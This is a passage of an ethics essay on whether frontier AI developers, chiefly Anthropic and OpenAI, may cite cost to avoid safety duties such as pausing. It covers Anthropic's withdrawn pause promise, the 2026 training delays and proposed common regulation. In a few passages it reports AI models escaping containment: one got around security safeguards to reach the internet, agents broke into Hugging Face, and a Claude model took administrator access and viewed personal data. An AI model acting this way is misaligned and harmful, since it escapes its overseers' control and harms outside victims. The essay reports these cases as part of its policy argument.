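More fundamentally, Murphy's view is about sharing the work of helping people, while the duty at issue here is to avoid endangering them. Anthropic says the total danger from AI depends on all developers, and the total danger on a road likewise depends on all drivers. But each driver still owes it to pedestrians to keep to a safe speed, even when others speed. An exception seems reasonable only where driving slowly would itself cause accidents, which is the earlier argument about making things worse.

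### What a promise adds

If you have promised to drive a friend to the airport at five in the morning, you can't cancel just because you would rather sleep, although that would have been a good reason not to offer. You may cancel if your child has to go to hospital. A promise requires you to bear a greater burden than you would otherwise have to, but not an unlimited one.

Some promises are harder to escape because their whole purpose is to make someone bear a particular cost. An insurer can't refuse to pay for a burned house because rebuilding is expensive. Anthropic's promise to pause was similar. It would have made a difference only when the company wanted to continue, which is when stopping costs the most. Anthropic had also promised to keep enough money available for a pause. So the expense of pausing can't by itself have released the company from its promise.

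A change that nobody foresaw might excuse a developer from its promise. Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, said when version 3.0 came out that the company had misjudged what conditions for policy and coordination would be like by then. However, Anthropic wrote in its announcement that it had known from the start that it would probably find some of the later safeguards difficult or impossible to achieve alone. It had hoped that governments would be helping by then. Someone who makes a promise knowing that it may become hard to keep, but hoping that it won't, has accepted at least part of that risk.

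People's reliance on the promise also matters. Mowshowitz quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, as saying that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to a mast, as Ulysses had his sailors bind him. When a critic complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a researcher there, quoted the commitment and replied that the critic evidently hadn't read it. Hubinger has since said he meant only that the policy drew clear lines, not that the lines would never move.

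The AI policy researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that Anthropic's staff had used the commitments to dismiss critics, to recruit people who cared about safety, and to promote voluntary policies when governments were more open to strict regulation. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, disputed parts of this but agreed that the policy had helped somewhat with recruitment. He also conceded that he and many other employees had shown poor judgment in making the commitments sound more ironclad than they turned out to be.

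If that is right, Anthropic resembles York's village guard, who had already benefited when her turn came. The company had already gained some of the trust and staff that the promise could bring before keeping it became burdensome. That makes withdrawing worse than never having promised. A rival that promised nothing hasn't let anyone down in this way, though it may be more dangerous.

Still, Anthropic need not keep the promise if doing so would endanger everyone. If you promised to return a neighbor's gun and he now wants it to shoot his brother, you should not return it. Mowshowitz and Habryka both think that Anthropic was right to abandon a policy it wasn't going to follow, but that people should still hold it to account for having made the promise. Feinberg takes a similar view of the backpacker, who was right to burn the furniture but still has to pay for it. It is less clear how Anthropic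 should make up for breaking its promise. Honest risk reports and a costly effort to bring about regulation seem reasonable, because they serve the people the promise was supposed to protect.

### Firefighters, doctors and demolition crews

Even a developer that never promised anything chose its line of work. A firefighter often has to enter a burning house to save a stranger, though a passer-by doesn't, and it would be odd for her to refuse just because the smoke is dangerous. A doctor who specializes in infectious diseases can't refuse every infectious patient. People in these jobs accept certain dangers in advance, usually with training and pay, and others rely on them to help.

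People who choose dangerous work don't accept unlimited danger. A firefighter may refuse to enter a building that is about to collapse when there is little hope of finding anyone alive. By choosing a trade, they give up only their complaints about the burdens that come with it. A doctor has to accept some risk of infection, but the hospital can't demand one of her kidneys because she chose medicine. The choice also has to be reasonably free, so a cleaner who took the only job in town has accepted less than a surgeon who had many offers.

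Testing, security and delay are part of the job of building dangerous AI models. Anthropic itself listed them in 2023, and its founders had plenty of other work open to them. A frontier developer has less reason to complain about the burdens of its work than a firefighter does, because somebody else created the danger the firefighter faces. The developer is more like a demolition company, which makes money by bringing down buildings in residential areas. If clearing the street is expensive, the company may charge more or turn down the job, but it may not go ahead while people are still in the street.

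Developers can also stop their work more easily than firefighters can. A firefighter who resigns during a fire abandons people who were counting on her, whereas a developer that stops training new models can keep its existing ones running. Anthropic planned in 2023 to give its partners continued access to existing models during a pause.

Anthropic might reply that it does belong with the firefighters, since others were going to build the technology anyway and it joined them to make the result safer. But people who take up a dangerous trade to protect others normally accept heavier burdens than people who do it for money. The reply would help Anthropic only if the world is safer with the company near the front of AI development, and its choice to enter the field doesn't show that it is.

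### The right to revise

The simplest defense is that Anthropic never promised to keep the policy unchanged. It reserved the right to amend the policy in every version, and it announced version 3.0 before reaching the levels at which it expected to be unable to comply. Williams and Freund add that the 2024 exception had made all the policy's commitments conditional in principle, although they think Anthropic gave people the impression that the promise to pause was binding and failed to correct that impression.

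A right to revise a policy need not include a right to remove its main commitment. A tenant whose landlord may change the house rules expects changes like new laundry hours, not a rule that ends her lease. In 2023 Anthropic gave adding a new safety level and adjusting its tests as examples of revisions, and it described a substantial loosening only as a response to an extreme emergency. Using the general right to remove the main commitment goes well beyond those examples. If the right did extend that far, Anthropic had promised little more than to give notice before changing its mind, which it did, but few people would have thought that promise important enough to print in bold.

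Another defense is that punishing a company for breaking voluntary promises will discourage others from making them. Viscusi had a similar worry about juries that punish companies for cost-benefit analysis. The danger is real, because a critic who attacks Anthropic for weakening its policy, but ignores a rival that never had much of one, gives both companies the wrong incentive. California's SB 53 creates a similar incentive, since it holds developers to frameworks they write themselves.

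But a promise reassures people only because breaking it would hurt whoever made it. If everyone forgave Anthropic immediately, companies might make more promises, but people would have little reason to believe them. The safety duty also doesn't depend on the promise. A developer that avoids criticism by promising nothing still has a duty to protect people from the risks it creates, so it shouldn't gain anything by staying silent.

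Williams and Freund describe a subtler drawback of strict promises. Under the old policy, admitting that a model had crossed a high threshold could have forced Anthropic to pause, so the company had a reason not to admit it. Karnofsky thinks this pressure distorted the company's risk assessments. The problem is worse when the tests are unclear. Anthropic found that its models passed most of the quick tests for biological knowledge, but this did not show that they were dangerous. But a company that judges the danger of its own models will feel some pressure like this whenever a finding of danger has consequences. Having an outsider judge would reduce the pressure and keep the consequences.

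Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first, mainly because they thought dropping the promise made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They came to see it more favorably, since they had never thought a pause was likely, and they prefer an honest policy to one the company won't follow. They also value the new risk reports, which cover some models Anthropic uses only internally. But they think the company could have promised more, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or board approval before it releases any model above a certain level of capability. Promises like these are a relatively small burden, so competition gives Anthropic much less reason to avoid them.

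Mowshowitz is harsher. He thinks Anthropic now has only intentions, and that its employees should stop using the word "committed". He expects the company to point to its rivals whenever caution becomes expensive. But on April 1, 2026, he promised to say publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period at a significant cost to itself.

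## Delays at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026: costs that were borne

Within eight months of Mowshowitz's promise, both Anthropic and OpenAI had held back work on their most capable models at some expense to themselves. Developers that cite cost as a reason not to take a safety measure are usually predicting how it would affect them. Because these two companies took some measures, there is now a little evidence of the actual effects.

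### What the companies held back

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI then paused some of its training, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) that the pause lasted two weeks and affected training that prepares the newest models for release. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it had also kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28.

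In September, one of OpenAI's internal models got around its security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. OpenAI responded by delaying the training of its most powerful models (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). On September 28, it also halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its own researchers had raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

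Anthropic postponed the pre-training of its next model, the long and expensive first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the decision in an essay on November 30. StanislavKrym (2026) reproduces part of the essay in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Pre-training would start at least six weeks late, in January instead of November. Anthropic wanted the time to improve the model's alignment, meaning how well it acts on human values and intentions, and to make its weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, harder to steal. Johnson (2026) notes in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei may extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with the progress by January.

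Anthropic also moved technical employees from teams that train and run models to safety and security projects. Dozens had already moved, and more than 100 others are now following, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to*. Whenever Anthropic trains a model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using that model in research on making later models more capable, though it can use the model for safety research immediately.

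According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Anthropic continued its smaller experiments during the delay, and Amodei expects them to make up for some of the lost time, but by no means all of it.

Anthropic had already held back a model called Mythos from February to June. Amodei wrote in October that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. Tech Trenches quotes the remark in *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post that is otherwise very critical of him.

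### What the delays cost and what Anthropic could afford

Anthropic told prospective investors that competitors with fewer safety constraints might improve their models faster than it did, and that its own precautions could affect its revenue growth, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). The warning is plausible, even though companies also list remote risks in these documents, because Anthropic sells mainly new models and loses revenue when the next one is late. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that more than 80% of the company's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old.

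Anthropic could afford to lose some money. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, finds that the company had raised $141 billion before its listing and still had $131 billion of it. It also had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) gives a net loss of $80.7 billion for the same period, but Mowshowitz explains that this loss arose because the company's rising value forced it to revalue notes it had issued.

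Anthropic's stock market debut on November 19 then raised about $81 billion, the most in history. Some of this may have gone to existing shareholders rather than to Anthropic, since Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists them among the sellers.

The staff transfers probably cost little in extra wages, because Anthropic was already paying most of these people. But the company loses the work they would have done to make models more capable.

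The 14-day wait sets research back by less than 14 days, because the researchers can keep working with the previous model. If the new model would make research 20% faster, they fall behind by 2.8 days of work at the old pace, which they could do in a little over two days at the new one. If it would double the pace, the wait sets them back a week. METR, a nonprofit that reviewed Anthropic's internal data, estimates that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in 2025, largely with the help of AI. But several models contributed to that increase, so a single new one presumably adds less.

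### Six weeks and six months

These delays are fairly good evidence against the claim that a frontier developer cannot slow down at all unless its rivals do. Anthropic postponed its training run on its own and, three weeks after disclosing this to investors, completed the largest stock market debut on record. If someone proposes another six-week delay for a similar reason, Anthropic cannot simply say that it would be unable to bear it.

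These delays are much weaker evidence about whether companies could bear longer stops. A company chooses when to delay and for how long, so it will tend to choose delays it can bear. Similarly, if we looked only at rescues people volunteered for, we would conclude that rescue usually involves little sacrifice.

The cost of a delay can also grow faster than its length. Suppose a developer is 12 weeks ahead of its nearest rival. A six-week delay halves its lead, but it still has the best model to sell. A second six-week delay would use up the lead, and a third would put it six weeks behind. If most customers buy whichever model is best, the third delay could cost far more than the first two together. Amodei says that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a delay of a few months may be enough to lose the lead.

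Anthropic also has bills that continue during a delay. Since late 2025 it has committed to paying at least $417 billion for chips and servers, more than three times what it had on hand before the listing. Yeni Şafak reports that the total could nearly double if it included planned contracts and those Anthropic can still cancel. One set of agreements, with SpaceX's AI business, will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available. Anthropic can use these computers to serve customers while it isn't training a new model, so a delay doesn't waste them. But if it had no new model to sell for a year, it might struggle to pay for them.

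This would be a real difficulty, but not a very good excuse. It would be like a delivery company signing a ten-year lease on twenty more vans and then saying it can't afford to take the old ones off the road for brake repairs. The lease made the repairs unaffordable, but the company knew when it signed that brakes need repairs. Anthropic had once promised to keep enough money available for a pause. It withdrew its promise to pause in February 2026, then made a deal with Amazon for at least $110 billion in April and its deals with SpaceX between May and October. Contracts like these may make a long stop much more expensive, but the developer chose to take on that expense too.

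Anthropic's shareholders might lose money in a longer stop, which would be a cost to third parties. But those who bought shares at the debut had plenty of warning. Nearly a third of Anthropic's 335-page IPO filing is about risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The filing also states that Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. Its directors therefore can't claim that the law obliges them to put the share price first. The shareholders' losses still matter, but it is hard to see how they could override the safety of people who never bought shares.

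Early in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he thinks companies can build it safely. None of these reasons is about the cost to Anthropic. He adds that the company would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, and he sets no condition about expense. Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei doesn't explain how he would find out that he was wrong, or why we should expect him to stop if he did.

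### Gifts and debts

Amodei describes Anthropic's recent steps as "voluntary and unilateral". "Voluntary" may only mean that no law forced Anthropic to act, not that the company did more than it had to. Someone who repays a loan before the lender asks for it also acts voluntarily, but he is still paying what he owes.

There is a reasonable case that Anthropic went beyond its duty. Under its current policy, the company promises a delay only if it has a clear lead over its competitors or strong evidence that they are all being careful, and Amodei gave neither as the reason for this one. He says no safety or security incident prompted it, and neither did any credible concern that one had occurred. The postponed model doesn't exist yet, so it hasn't hurt anyone.

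But Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security for the next generation of models than it had at the time. It isn't clear why the company needed six weeks to improve the existing standard if that standard was already good enough for training a more capable model. If it wasn't, going ahead would have exposed people to a danger that Anthropic knew how to reduce.

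A defender can reply that safety isn't all or nothing, and that a careful company may want a margin above what it owes. That is also true of restaurants. However, Anthropic says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Amodei thinks this is typical of what AI is now uncovering across the industry, which suggests that Anthropic was no more careless than other companies and that looking for these problems has become much cheaper. Under Learned Hand's formula, a precaution that was once too expensive becomes obligatory when its price falls far enough, even if nobody else in the industry takes it.

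Both companies' systems had also already harmed other people. OpenAI's two training delays each followed a failure of its own safeguards, so they look much more like obligations than generosity. We don't thank the cyclist for giving up his ride if he stops after knocking the child into the pond. The September delay was particularly hard to avoid, because the model's behavior had just shown that OpenAI could not reliably contain it.

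The connection is less direct in Anthropic's case. Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that Claude had hacked three organizations during tests. According to its filing, one early model gained administrator access to an outside system, changed its settings and looked at someone's personal data. A testing partner had mistakenly left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic presumably owes the victims an apology, help with repairs and perhaps money, and delaying the start of an unrelated training run gives them none of these. But the hacks are relevant to the delay because they made it harder to believe that existing controls were sufficient for a more capable model.

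Amodei's view of liability seems to support the stricter reading. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that AI companies should be liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, and that obeying new AI laws should not shield them. If companies already owe reasonable care, Anthropic may have been obliged to do at least some of what it did voluntarily.

It seems most likely, then, that OpenAI had a duty to delay, and that Anthropic had a duty to accept at least a large part of its own delays. The 14-day wait is more likely to go beyond duty, since Amodei calls it an experiment and nobody yet knows whether two weeks would prevent anything.

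Some people would say that the companies still haven't met most of their safety duties. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI over safety concerns in 2024, doesn't believe anyone can scale up AI safely at present. He thinks the companies should stop using their vast computing power to improve their models. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) quotes him as saying that people who work on scaling "are doing something wrong". If he is right, a six-week delay is welcome but fulfils only a small part of the companies' duty, so it would be odd to call it generous.

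Whether a delay was a gift or something the developer owed affects what the developer can argue next time. If Anthropic's delay was a gift, the company might argue that it has already sacrificed more than it had to, and that its rivals should go next. Pummer's view allows something like this for people who have rescued many strangers. If Anthropic owed the delay, it can't make that argument. Even a gift doesn't excuse anyone from a separate debt. A tenant who gives his savings to a hospital still has to pay the rent, and a developer that spends heavily on unusual safety projects can't use that spending as an excuse to skip ordinary ones.

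### If slowing down pays

Critics doubt that the companies sacrificed much. In September, before Anthropic announced its delay, *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (EconoTimes, 2026), republished from The Conversation, listed several ways a slowdown could benefit the leading developers. It could postpone stricter laws, such as Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on artificial superintelligence. Expensive safety standards and limits on chip exports could keep smaller and Chinese competitors from catching up. The companies could also recoup some of their spending on existing models. And if progress slowed for other reasons, such as a shortage of good training data, safety would be a convenient explanation.

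Most of these benefits would come from a slowdown that all the leading companies joined. A developer that delays alone doesn't block its competitors, and may help them catch up. Anthropic's delay could still benefit it in other ways. Its model weights are among its most valuable property, so protecting them better against theft is partly an investment in its own assets. A reputation for caution also helps it hire. Amodei writes that many people have joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down.

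Tech Trenches asks how anyone outside Anthropic could know that the delay happened, since nobody else saw the original schedule or will see pre-training begin. The author believes that Anthropic did postpone something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But he points out that Anthropic kept releasing models it could sell. It released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more models on November 9, ten days before its shares began trading.

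He also notes that the shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines, and concludes that investors did not regard it as a cost. This is weak evidence because, as he points out himself, index funds had to buy the shares that day when MSCI added the company to its global indexes. Anthropic had also disclosed the delay on October 26, so investors had already had a month to take it into account.

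If the critics are right that slowing down benefits the companies, the companies deserve less admiration for it, but they still may not stop, because a precaution protects people just as well when it is profitable. The critics' argument also weakens any developer's claim that cost excuses it from safety duties. On Sobel's measure, whatever a company gains from better security, easier hiring or a friendlier government reduces the cost it can complain about, possibly to nothing.

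The critics' argument also limits what supporters of stricter duties can prove. If Anthropic gained from its delay, its survival is weak evidence that it could bear a delay that brought it no benefit. Someone who dismisses the delay as a publicity stunt therefore cannot consistently cite it to show that safety is affordable.

If a slowdown shuts out competitors, other people may face higher prices and less choice. Suppose complying with a safety law costs every developer $100 million a year. That is about 0.3% of the $33.2 billion in revenue that Anthropic reported for the first nine months of 2026, but a fifth of the revenue of a rival that earns $500 million. This is a good reason to design the law carefully, perhaps by having a public body pay for some of the tests. But the small developer still shouldn't be allowed to train a dangerous model, just as the factory owner must buy brakes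 for his vans even if he is poor.

### One rule for every developer

Amodei wants a federal law that would require developers to assess a model's risks before training it, let regulators block dangerous models, and place independent evaluators inside the companies. Developers would also have to wait roughly 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to improve later ones. He wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", and he presumably includes his own company, Anthropic.

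A few hours after Amodei published his essay, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how far a superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, which developers could raise as safety methods improved. OpenAI says it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it. It also wants the industry to agree on common safety standards, because otherwise cautious companies will lose out to competitors that ignore the risks. But as UA.News points out, OpenAI doesn't explain what governments should do or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Therefore, only Amodei is clearly asking for binding rules.

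When a company delays a new model on its own, the model arrives later and the company falls behind others that didn't wait. Common rules appeal to developers because a rule that delays everybody equally prevents the second problem. Under such a rule, the developer with a 12-week lead would keep that lead.

| Length of delay | Its lead if it delays alone | Its lead if its rival has to delay too |
|---|---|---|
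| None | 12 weeks | 12 weeks |
| 6 weeks | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| 12 weeks | None | 12 weeks |
| 18 weeks | 6 weeks behind | 12 weeks |

The rule makes a long delay much easier to bear because customers can't switch to a rival that skipped the safety work, and a less careful company doesn't take the lead. A developer can therefore no longer cite those dangers as a reason to go ahead. Every developer still earns money from its new models later than it hoped and has to pay for its computers in the meantime, and users wait longer.

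Common rules may matter even more for limits on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. Mowshowitz takes Anthropic's filing to mean that the company will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve recursive self-improvement. A company that believes this can't easily give up the goal alone, but it could support a law that stops all developers from going too fast.

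A developer that asks for such a law also admits that it could bear the cost of a delay if its rivals had to bear it too. Until the law passes, the developer can complain only about the extra cost of acting alone, which Anthropic showed in November that it could bear for at least a short time. It would be strange, though not quite contradictory, for a developer to tell Congress that every company should have to wait and then treat its own waiting as pure charity. People can support a higher tax without owing the money before the law passes. But a tax usually pays for something that everyone ought to help provide, whereas a safety law stops each developer from endangering other people, who have a claim not to be endangered even before Congress acts.

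A draft bill that leaked in October gives some reason to doubt how strict a law Anthropic wants. Anthropic had been promoting the bill in Congress. According to Tech Trenches, it would have let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic soon said that it would revise that part, and Amodei now wants states to remain free to go further in most areas. Critics call this sort of lobbying regulatory capture, meaning that a leading company writes the rules to suit itself, and the leaked draft fits that description better than the essay does. The economist Alex Tabarrok answers that real capture happens slowly and mostly out of sight, whereas people are arguing about AI rules in public.

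An American law would not bind Chinese developers. Amodei puts American companies at most 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, so a six-week delay would use up an eighth to a quarter of a lead of that size. He wants to protect the lead by restricting exports of advanced chips, and thinks it is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz agrees, and thinks the lead may be larger. If they are right, competition with China is a reason to limit the length of a common delay, but not to reject it.

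The law would also have to work. Mowshowitz worries that companies, including xAI, Meta and Anthropic, could write flattering risk reports if they wanted to. Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, but he thinks that promise has already shrunk. The companies do give evaluators some access, but full access is expensive and would expose trade secrets. A legal requirement could at least make every developer accept the same exposure. But if some developers can evade the law, the honest ones will still be delaying alone.
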